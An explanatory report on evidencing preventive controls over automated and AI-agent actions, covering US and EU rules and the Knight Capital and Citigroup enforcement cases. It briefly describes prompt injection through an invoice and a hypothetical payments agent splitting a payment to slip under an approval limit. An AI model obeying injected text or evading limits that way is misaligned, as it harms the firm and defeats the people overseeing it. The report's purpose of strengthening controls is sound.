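# Showing regulators that controls stop harmful automated actions before they happen

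## Preventive controls and what it means to demonstrate one

Internal control is the accountant's term for the arrangements that keep an organisation's activities within its own rules and the law, such as a second signature on a cheque, a password, or a monthly comparison of the books with the bank statement. COSO, a joint committee of American accounting and finance bodies, publishes a framework for judging them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) quotes COSO's definition, which is roughly a process by which a company's board, managers and staff obtain reasonable assurance of meeting their objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. Reasonable assurance is less than absolute assurance, and US securities law defines it as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Since 1977 the Foreign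 Corrupt Practices Act has required US public companies to keep controls that require management's authorisation for transactions and access to assets.

Regulated firms let software make payments, place trades, approve applications and change records, and they increasingly give this work to AI agents. Regulators, auditors and compliance officers want to know what stops a harmful action before it takes effect. A log of completed actions is not evidence of this, because it only records what the software did.

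### One payment, three kinds of control

An invented insurer pays about 6,000 supplier invoices a year through an accounts-payable agent ("the payments agent"). The agent has three tools, which let it read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up suppliers in a file of names and approved bank accounts, and send payments to the bank through the firm's payment software. The insurer forbids payments to accounts not listed in the supplier file. An invoice for $48,000 arrives, apparently from a cleaning contractor the firm has used for years, with a note saying that the contractor has changed banks. A fraudster wrote the note, and the agent prepares the payment.

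The payment software applies a preventive control when it compares the account number with the supplier file and refuses to send the money if the two don't match. If the money has already left and a clerk finds the mismatch while checking yesterday's payments, that check is a detective control. Recalling the money from the receiving bank is corrective, and so is a new procedure for handling changes of bank details. Both fit the definition that Shared Assessments' *Corrective Control* (2021) reproduces from the US bank examiners' glossary, in which a corrective control lessens the impact of an adverse event and reduces the risk of another.

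*Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Congress's audit office (GAO) writes for federal agencies and other organisations may adopt, distinguishes prevention from detection mainly by timing. A preventive control acts before the unintended event and a detective control acts after it, so nobody can classify a control without first naming the event. Suppose the clerk reviews the day's payments at five o'clock. If the insurer sends payments in an overnight batch and the clerk can pull one out, the review is preventive. If the insurer switches to instant payments, the same review at the same hour is detective. GAO notes that many of the activities it lists as examples could be either, depending on when or how an organisation carries them out. It lists data matching under both headings and security logging only under detection.

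GAO asks managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective and generally work well against fraud and improper payments. Detection is only as useful as the correction that follows, which can be poor. GAO estimates that fraud took up to $135 billion of $800 billion in US pandemic assistance, and a GAO official said the government had collected "cents on the dollar" despite thousands of criminal cases and repayment agreements (The Washington Times, 2026). Preventive controls can also block legitimate payments, as when a rule that refuses unlisted accounts refuses a contractor who really has changed banks. GAO therefore expects a mix of preventive and detective controls, with faster and stronger detection where a firm cannot put the better preventive control in place.

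### How an agent differs from fixed automation

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies automated invoice payment long before AI agents existed. A conventional program reads the amount and the account number from fixed places on a form, compares them with stored values, and pays or stops. A programmer wrote every branch in advance, and an auditor can read each one.

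The payments agent has the goal of paying valid invoices and works out the steps itself. It might look up the supplier before or after reading the whole invoice, try again after a refusal, or split one payment into several. Greg Ruppert is an executive at FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* similarly defines agents as planning, deciding and acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". He adds that they may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes, and that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A clerk, for example, might remember that this contractor always telephones before changing anything.

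Two further properties matter to anyone giving evidence about an agent. First, its behaviour can vary between runs, because the underlying model usually draws its output from a range of probable continuations. The same invoice may therefore lead to a different sequence of steps the second time it is processed. Second, text that the agent reads can redirect it. The model receives the firm's instructions and the words on an invoice as one body of text, so it may follow a line such as "update our bank details before paying" as an instruction, even though the firm meant the invoice only as data. Security specialists call a deliberate attempt of this kind prompt injection.

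Benchmarking, an established way for auditors to rely on automated controls, is hard to apply to an agent. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing US public companies' controls over financial reporting, allows an auditor who has tested a fully automated control to conclude in a later year that it remains effective without repeating the specific tests. The auditor must be able to verify that nobody has changed the control and that the general controls over programs and access still work. This reasoning requires a component that does the same thing every time until somebody alters it. It therefore applies to a fixed comparison of account numbers in the payment software, but not to an instruction never to pay an unlisted account, which the agent could disobey even after following it many times.

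The agent also combines duties that firms have learned to separate. The Center for Audit Quality describes a standard preventive control under which an employee who can initiate a payment to a vendor may not also sign the cheque. This makes errors and misconduct less likely, because two people would have to make the same mistake or collude. If the insurer let its payments agent edit the supplier file as well as send money, a single misleading invoice could lead the agent to change the approved account and then pay it, and the check that compares the payment with the approved account would pass.

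### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Calling a control effective involves at least two claims. The first is design effectiveness, which means that the control would prevent the harm if it worked as described. The second is operating effectiveness, which means that it did work as described throughout the period under review. The PCAOB has auditors test the two separately. To test design, auditors ask whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operation, they ask whether the control is running as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

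The insurer's account check can pass on design and still fail on operation. The check is designed to refuse payment to any account not listed in the supplier file, which would have stopped the $48,000 payment. But suppose the payment software lost its connection to the supplier file after an update in March and released every payment unchecked for three weeks.

The opposite failure is easier to overlook, because the records look so good. Suppose the insurer relies instead on a rule that any payment above $10,000 needs a manager's approval, and the software enforces it without a single lapse all year. The payments agent, meeting a refusal, divides the $48,000 into five payments of $9,600. Each is below the limit and each goes out. The control ran exactly as designed and the design did not prevent the harm. (GAO is stricter about the words here: in its scheme a badly designed control cannot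 count as operating effectively at all, however reliably it runs.)

Between design and operation GAO places a third stage, implementation, which means that the control exists and the organisation has put it into use. If the insurer wrote and approved an account check and tried it out on a test system, but never switched it on in the live one, the check would fail at this stage. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), a draft US government guide to testing security controls, similarly has assessors determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The last phrase matters for the divided payment, because an assessor who checked only whether the approval rule ran would have found nothing wrong. COSO says more briefly that the components of internal control should be "present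 and functioning".

A single demonstration is not enough to show operating effectiveness, which covers a period of time. Under GAO's standards, managers determine whether the control was applied as designed and at the relevant times, how consistently it was applied, and by whom or by what means. If an organisation used substantially different controls at different times, managers evaluate each one separately. For example, an insurer that replaced its account check with a substantially different one in June would evaluate both checks for that year.

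The distinction also matters for suppliers' audit reports. Many firms rent their payment software, and the provider may hire an auditor to report on its controls. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a type 1 report covers the description and design of those controls, while a type 2 report also covers their operating effectiveness. A firm therefore cannot use a type 1 report to prove that the provider's controls worked all year.

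### Who asks for the evidence

Producing the evidence is management's job. Securities and Exchange Commission guidance, quoted by the Center for Audit Quality, makes a public company's managers responsible for keeping documentation that reasonably supports their own yearly assessment of controls over financial reporting and lets a third party consider the work behind it. The people who ask for this evidence have different jobs, so a document that satisfies one may be of little use to another.

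In the narrow sense, a regulator writes the rules, while an examiner inspects individual firms for a supervisory agency. The two often work for the same agency, and people often call both "regulators". A 2024 speech from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, distinguishes the employees who supervise banks from those who develop regulations and guidance, and notes that other people call the supervisors "examiners" or "regulators". The OCC's November bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the US government's current name for AI, illustrates the distinction. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI and agents, but it sets no expectations for banks, and banks do not need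 to measure themselves against it. An examiner can therefore ask a bank questions about its agent that no rule spells out.

The external auditor is an independent accountant who gives an opinion to shareholders. US law requires most large public companies to get an auditor's opinion on their controls over financial reporting. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor looks for weaknesses that could let a material misstatement into the financial statements, and controls can either prevent the misstatement or detect it in time. If the insurer sends $48,000 to a fraudster, discovers it the next morning and records the loss correctly, its accounts are still accurate even though the money is gone. A clean audit opinion is therefore weak evidence that a firm stops bad payments before they go out.

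Internal auditors work for the firm. They test controls and report what they find to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting. Compliance officers, who also work for the firm, determine what the law requires of each activity and check that the business does it. They are often the first to ask what a new agent cannot do. The PCAOB lets external auditors use the work of internal auditors and other company personnel, and they can rely on it more when those people are more competent and objective. It normally expects people whose core function is testing or compliance to be more competent and objective than other personnel. The greater the risk attached to a control, the more of the work the external auditor needs to do personally. External auditors are not part of the firm's system of controls, so the insurer cannot list its yearly audit among the things that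 stop a bad payment.

### Why a working control leaves so little trace

If the account check misses a wrong payment, the evidence includes a debit at the bank, an entry in the ledger and a contractor asking why nobody has paid. If the check stops the payment, the only evidence is at best a denial record, which shows that somebody proposed an action and which rule refused it. Some preventive controls, including very strong ones, leave no record at all. For example, if the insurer never gives the payments agent permission to edit the supplier file, the agent may never attempt an edit.

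A year without a bad payment is weak evidence that the check works. If the insurer ends December without one payment to an unlisted account, the check may have stopped several, but it is also possible that no fraudster tried, or that a bad payment went out and nobody has noticed. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 carries false bank details, independently of the others. A firm that pays 6,000 invoices a year with no control then has a chance of 0.9999 to the power 6,000, or about 55%, of making no fraudulent payments. The number of bad payments depends on how often somebody attempts one and on what share of attempts succeeds, so a count of zero may reflect few attempts rather than an effective control.

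Auditing standards take the same position without relying on the arithmetic. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and does not let them infer that it is effective from the absence of misstatements elsewhere in the audit. A clean record may affect the auditor's view of the risk, and so how much testing to do, but it cannot replace the test. The severity of a weakness likewise depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail, not on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a firm can have a serious deficiency without any losses.

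The PCAOB ranks kinds of test by how much evidence they produce, from asking people (the least) through watching the work and inspecting documents to performing the control again (the most). Asking people is never enough by itself. For the payments agent, the strongest kind would include a negative test, in which a tester deliberately submits an invoice with an unlisted account to see whether the software refuses it. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. If the test payment goes out, the insurer knows at once that it has a problem, but a refusal shows only that the control worked for one invoice, on one day, by one route to the bank.

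## Which rules require prevention and which require records

How much evidence the insurer needs beyond one refused test payment depends largely on the verb in the rule that applies. Some rules require a firm to prevent an action, some to monitor or record it, and some to be able to demonstrate that its measures are adequate. Most combine several of these duties, and each duty calls for different evidence.

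### Reading the operative words

Where a rule requires a firm to prevent an action, the firm has to show that its system refuses the action before it takes effect. The evidence starts with the enforcement point, where the system allows, holds or refuses a proposed action. For the payments agent, this is the account check in the payment software. The insurer would show how it has configured the check, the results of its negative tests, and denial records from ordinary use. It would also have to deal with bypass paths, which are ways money could leave without passing the check, such as a second login to the bank's website.

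Under a "reasonably designed to prevent" rule, compliance depends on how the firm designed its controls, so a single bad payment does not prove that the firm broke the rule. The firm needs to test its controls and record the reason for each control and limit. The insurer would struggle to defend its $10,000 approval limit because split payments can evade it.

A duty to monitor requires a firm to show what it watches, how soon an alert appears, who receives it and what that person did next. A duty to record requires records that are complete, accurate and protected against alteration. A firm can meet this duty even if the records show payments it should never have made. If a firm must "be able to demonstrate" compliance, as under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it carries the burden of proof, so missing evidence can be a breach even where the underlying measure worked.

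The deadline for a control also depends on what the rule requires a company to prevent. A company that has to prevent a misstatement in its annual accounts may have months to find a wrong payment, but a broker that has to prevent an order from entering an exchange must stop it before it is sent.

One regulation can contain all of these duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, governs investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must block certain orders before they reach a trading venue and generate real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. It must also run surveillance that reports signs of market manipulation by the following trading day, and reconcile its own trading logs with those of venues and brokers. The preamble states that "different types of risks should be addressed by different types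 of controls". Blocking and surveillance fall under separate articles, so surveillance reports would not show an examiner that a firm meets the blocking requirement.

### Why the SEC required prevention in trading

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a private trading venue. The SEC explained its reasoning in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule. At the time, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identifier without passing orders through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody filtered the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know what the customer was doing and could not stop it. Some brokers accepted their customers' word that the customers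 had controls.

The SEC's main argument for pre-trade controls was speed. A trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept sending orders averaging 300 shares at $20, the total would grow by $6 million a second, and a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. No review of completed trades could catch this in time, and the SEC concluded that effective financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis".

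The harm could also spread well beyond the broker. The SEC cited 6 May 2010, when prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, as an example of how fast a shock can move through connected markets. A broker free to choose between prevention and detection would have little reason to consider losses to others.

The rule therefore requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to prevent the entry of orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and specifies that they do this "by rejecting orders". The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or that look mistaken in price or size. The SEC gives the example of somebody who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but types in 2 shares at $2,000. Other required controls block orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade, and keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems.

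Several commenters wanted a looser rule. One proposed that brokers measure exposure from executed trades and block further orders once a customer had exceeded the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up exposure very quickly, and told brokers to count orders as they enter them. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to execute if a reasonable model supports the discount and the broker keeps checking the model. The same choice arises with any running limit on automated actions. If the insurer allowed its agent $100,000 of payments a day but counted only those the bank had confirmed, the agent could send several times that amount while confirmations were pending.

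Even so, the SEC does not require every check to happen before the trade. The pre-trade duty covers requirements that a broker can effectively meet only before entering the order, such as observing a trading halt. Manipulation usually appears as a pattern across many trades, so brokers can check for it afterward, but their surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. An evidence file for Rule 15c3-5 therefore needs both denial records and surveillance records.

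The rule requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". In the SEC's view, a customer that ran the checks on its own orders would in effect be policing itself. The broker may buy software from a supplier independent of the customer, and the supplier may host it. But the broker's staff must be able to watch the controls in real time, and only the broker may decide to change a limit. The SEC also said that brokers could not rely on an exchange's statements about its own risk tools and had to carry out their own due diligence. The one exception to exclusive control is for regulatory controls that depend on knowing the ultimate customer. A broker may allocate these by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to run them, but it remains responsible and must keep reviewing how well they work. A supplier's contract or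 brochure is therefore poor evidence on its own. The broker has to show who can alter the settings and what its own staff checked.

The broker must review whether the controls work at least once a year, following written procedures, and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply and that the review took place. The SEC wanted to hold the most senior manager responsible, so it did not adopt some commenters' suggestion that a chief risk officer or an outside firm certify instead. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certificate, so an examiner who receives it can reasonably ask for the tests.

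The commenters also argued that the rule would cost far more than the SEC estimated. One put outside maintenance at more than $1 million a year, and another put suitable systems at more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had controls close to what the rule required. It accepted that small brokers would lose a speed advantage but judged the rule worth that loss. It let each broker set its own limits, since a firm with retail customers needs different ones from a firm that serves high-speed traders.

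### The European list of controls

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, uses the same verb. Under Article 17, a firm that trades by algorithm needs systems and controls that "prevent the sending of erroneous orders". Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 then lists the means:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside set prices.
- Maximum order values stop orders worth an unusual amount of money.
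- Maximum order volumes stop orders for an unusual quantity.
- Message limits stop a program from flooding a venue with orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run and disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The list makes part of the evidence more mechanical than in the United States. A US broker explains why its set of controls is reasonable, while a European firm first has to show that it runs each of the five for every instrument it trades by algorithm, and then justify the limits. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, accepts that a control may not suit a firm's trading, or that another control may already do its job, and expects the firm to give its reasons in its annual self-assessment. The briefing is non-binding,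 although ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in inspections. In it, ESMA also interprets Article 15 as requiring hard blocks, which are refusals the trader cannot override.

Under RTS 6, a firm may release a blocked order for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The firm needs evidence of each step. Otherwise, an examiner who finds that a blocked order later went through cannot tell whether the firm authorised an exception or someone bypassed the control.

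Under RTS 6, the firm's risk management function writes a validation report each year, internal audit audits it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The chief executive does not have to sign a certificate. The European Commission also requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including who made it and when, who approved it, and what it changed. These records support a firm's claim that its controls prevent harmful actions, because a test from January proves little about June if nobody can say what changed in between.

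The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the UK regulator's handbook, requires exchanges and other venues to also have their own price collars and maximum order sizes and values. ESMA expects firms not to rely solely on these venue controls. A firm that gives customers direct electronic access to a venue must pass their orders through controls whose limits only the firm can set, which is close to the American position.

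### Rules that leave the mix to the firm

Trading is unusually easy to regulate in this way because an order consists mostly of a few numbers, which a computer can compare with a limit before the order leaves. Lawmakers who write rules for hospitals, drug factories or every business that holds personal data cannot list the forbidden actions so exactly, and for some harms, discovering them afterwards is good enough. So their rules tend to name a result or a level of protection and let the firm choose how to reach it.

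Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the law behind the yearly management assessment and the auditor's opinion on a US public company's controls over financial reporting. Exchange Act Rule 13a-15 defines those controls to include reasonable assurance regarding "prevention or timely detection" of unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the accounts. A company can choose either, which is why the insurer could pass its audit after losing the $48,000.

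The GDPR places more emphasis on prevention but does not prescribe particular blocks. Under Article 25, an organisation must by default process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. An agent that can open every customer's file to answer one customer's question is hard to reconcile with this requirement, regardless of what the access log records. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking account of cost and the state of the art, and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. Article 5 requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance with the basic principles of data protection.

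DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9, headed "Protection and prevention", requires firms to limit access to systems and data to what approved activities need. Article 10 covers the detection of anomalous activity, and Article 17 requires firms to record all technology-related incidents. DORA does not specify which transactions a firm's software must refuse. The firm's management body approves the risk-management framework and is responsible for it, and the firm must give its supervisor a report on its review of the framework on request.

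The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information in the US, has an access requirement that fits AI agents well. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must allow access only to "persons or software programs" to which they have granted rights. A separate requirement is to "record and examine" activity in the systems that hold the information. A hospital that logs everything its scheduling agent opens, but has never limited what the agent can open, has evidence only for the second requirement. The US health department proposed a stricter version of the rule in January 2025.

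For drug and device makers, the US Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997, requires both records and prevention. Systems must keep time-stamped audit trails of who created, changed or deleted an electronic record. They must also enforce the permitted sequence of steps and use authority checks so that only authorised people can sign a record, alter it or carry out an operation. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail and validation provisions but would continue to enforce the access, sequence and authority checks. Other FDA regulations may still require the underlying records, so a manufacturer cannot rely on that guidance to drop its logs.

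The European counterpart is Annex 11 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The 2011 version is a guideline worded with "should" throughout, but inspectors use it to judge whether manufacturers meet binding GMP law. It calls for restricted access, and for systems that let only a Qualified Person, the expert legally responsible for releasing medicines, certify a batch. Whether a system needs an audit trail depends on a risk assessment. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 for AI. The draft Annex 22 would require prevention by barring generative AI from critical manufacturing uses. Manufacturers need to check which versions are in effect before they rely on the 2011 text or treat the drafts as law.

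### The EU AI Act after the deferral

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires a process for managing risks, including removing or reducing them through design as far as technically feasible. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively to "prevent or minimise" risks, and that they can override an output or stop the system. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and security against attack. Article 12 covers records and requires that the system can log events automatically. Unlike RTS 6, which does so for orders, none of these articles lists actions that a system must refuse. A stop button is weak evidence of prevention unless somebody can press it before the harmful action takes effect.

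Those articles mainly concern the provider, while Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. One firm may have both roles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces definitions under which a provider can be a firm that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. An insurer that built its own high-risk system would then need the provider's design evidence as well as the deployer's logs.

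The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, and its preamble cites late technical standards and late arrangements for national supervision. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Both providers and deployers get the extra time, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Once the EU publishes the standards in its Official Journal, firms that follow them will be presumed to comply. Until then, a firm has to argue that its controls are adequate without an agreed standard to measure them against.

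Many financial systems will remain outside the high-risk class even after 2027. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use, although the list is reviewed annually. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, lists credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing as high-risk uses. A bank's lending system may therefore need logs and human oversight under the AI Act, while its trading algorithms fall under MiFID II.

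The Act's most direct language about prevention concerns AI-generated sexual material. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates the ban from 2 December 2026. For systems that were not built for this purpose but could foreseeably produce such material, much depends on the provider's safeguards. Under the European Union's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the harm. A record of harmful images already generated would not meet that standard, and the word "demonstrably" implies that the provider needs test results.

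### The rules compared

"Both" in the table means that the rule contains preventive duties as well as duties to keep records.

| Rule | Sector | Prevention or records | Who must attest | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with market access | Both, with automated refusal before the trade | Chief executive, yearly | Yes |
| MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 | EU algorithmic trading | Both, with five listed pre-trade controls | Senior management approves a yearly validation report | Yes |
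| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | US public companies | Documented assessment; the company may prevent or detect | Management, and an outside auditor at larger companies | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 12, 14, 15 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | Both; the provider chooses most preventive measures | Provider signs a declaration of conformity | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
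| GDPR Articles 25 and 32 | Personal data in any sector | Measures suited to the risk, with a duty to demonstrate compliance | No routine attestation | Yes |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Both | No certificate; the management body approves the framework | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | US drugs, devices and other FDA-regulated products | Both | Users certify only that their electronic signatures are binding | Yes, with limited enforcement of some provisions |
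| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Medicines made for the EU | Both, with audit trails based on risk | No separate attestation | Guideline that inspectors apply under binding law |
| EU GMP Annex 22 (2025 draft) | AI in medicines manufacturing | Both, and no generative AI in critical uses | No separate attestation | Not as a draft |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health information | Both | No routine attestation | Yes |

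If the insurer operates in the EU and has shares listed in New York, Sarbanes-Oxley and DORA would apply to its payments agent, as would the GDPR wherever an invoice names a person. None of these laws expressly requires the insurer to refuse a payment to an unlisted account. DORA comes closest, because its limits on access affect whether the agent may edit the supplier file. The prohibition comes from the insurer's own policy, so the insurer has to write it down precisely, name the account check as the control that enforces it, and explain why a check after payment would be too late. Without that document, an examiner can test the agent only against general wording, and the insurer has no agreed statement of what its negative tests should prove.

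## What enforcement cases treat as a failure to prevent

When a regulator fines a firm over its controls, it usually publishes a timeline of the incident and says which control it thinks should have prevented it. The best-documented cases come from securities trading, where Rule 15c3-5 and its British and European counterparts require firms to block erroneous orders. None of the cases below involved an AI agent. The firms in the three main cases settled, two of them without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the regulators' claims about what a missing control would have done.

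### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

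In July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares customers had already received. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which started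 Power Peg there too.

Knight had warnings before and during the incident. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw on PMON, the firm's main risk monitor, that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. PMON tracked trades after they had happened, did not display the limit and sent no automatic alerts. Knight had not linked the e-mails, the monitor or the account limit to the entry of orders, so the router kept trading while people looked for the cause.

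Knight also had preventive controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so those checks rightly passed them. The error arose later, inside the router, and Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving it with those entering. A cap on order prices carried through to the smaller orders, but it did not cover customer orders received before the opening, which included all 212. The insurer would have the same problem if faulty software sent one approved payment to the bank fifty times after it had passed the account check.

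Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Besides breaches of short-selling rules, the SEC found that Knight:

- lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left the router for the market;
- had not linked a firm-wide capital limit to the entry of orders, and relied on tools that could not stop an order;
- lacked adequate procedures for installing code, handling unused code and responding to incidents;
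- kept an incomplete and partly inaccurate written description of its controls;
- did not adequately review whether the controls were effective; and
- had a defective chief executive's certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

Knight's compliance staff assessed the controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they satisfied it. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order.

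Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight restricted that system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based securities firm, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls held back most of the order, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. Two British regulators investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on the incident. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises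 the soundness of large financial firms, also covers the four years before it.

The trader worked on a Delta One desk, which sells derivatives that closely track share prices. The trader was entering a basket, which is a single instruction to trade many stocks. The order system had one field for a basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,700. Another field should have shown the basket's true value, but its price feed was down, so the software substituted a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader took this for the expected figure and did not check other fields that had the correct total.

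The order system then opened a pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, but most came from soft blocks, which are warnings or holds that the requester can override. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list. Another pop-up correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

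The two regulators count the hard blocks differently. The FCA counts two types of limit, which were $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock in the basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts the 65 warning lines in the pop-up. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders, which is consistent with 65 warnings if seven of those orders broke both limits and produced two warnings each.

The FCA also traces the basket through Citigroup's systems:

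| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Algorithmic trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after the first pop-up. By then, 283 of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm had traded in part. Nearly all the suspensions therefore came after the first sales and prevented only the sale of the remaining shares. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

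Both regulators identify a hard block on the total value of a basket as the main missing control. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion at the time of the incident, but the firm had never installed it in the European version of the order system. The London desk had a soft block at $100 million. With the price feed down, the software could not calculate the basket's value, and a message at the bottom of the 711 lines stated only that the figure could not be found. The soft block did not fail closed, meaning that it did not refuse a basket whose value it could not check.

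Another hard block compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume. Citigroup applied it only to orders that went directly to exchanges and outside brokers, so orders sent through the algorithm bypassed it. In the FCA's view, the block would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had covered them. Citigroup added both blocks within 11 days of the incident.

The firm's detective controls did not make up for the gap. The algorithmic trading system generated 284 alerts about oversized orders, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it escalated none of them. A separate team monitored for disorderly trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the error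 while checking the desk's overall risk for another reason.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### What the 79% rating measured

Citigroup's internal auditors had examined the Delta One business four years earlier. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, their June 2018 report covered 19 controls, nine preventative and ten detective. The auditors judged that all 19 operated effectively but that four were badly designed. They rated the business's overall control effectiveness at 79%.

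The rating appears to be the share of tested controls that passed on both design and operation, since 15 divided by 19 is 79%. It does not measure the chance that the business would stop a harmful order, because a simple count gives a next-day reconciliation the same weight as a block on a $444 billion basket. To estimate that chance, the auditors would have had to consider which errors were likely, which controls applied to each, and how much money was at stake.

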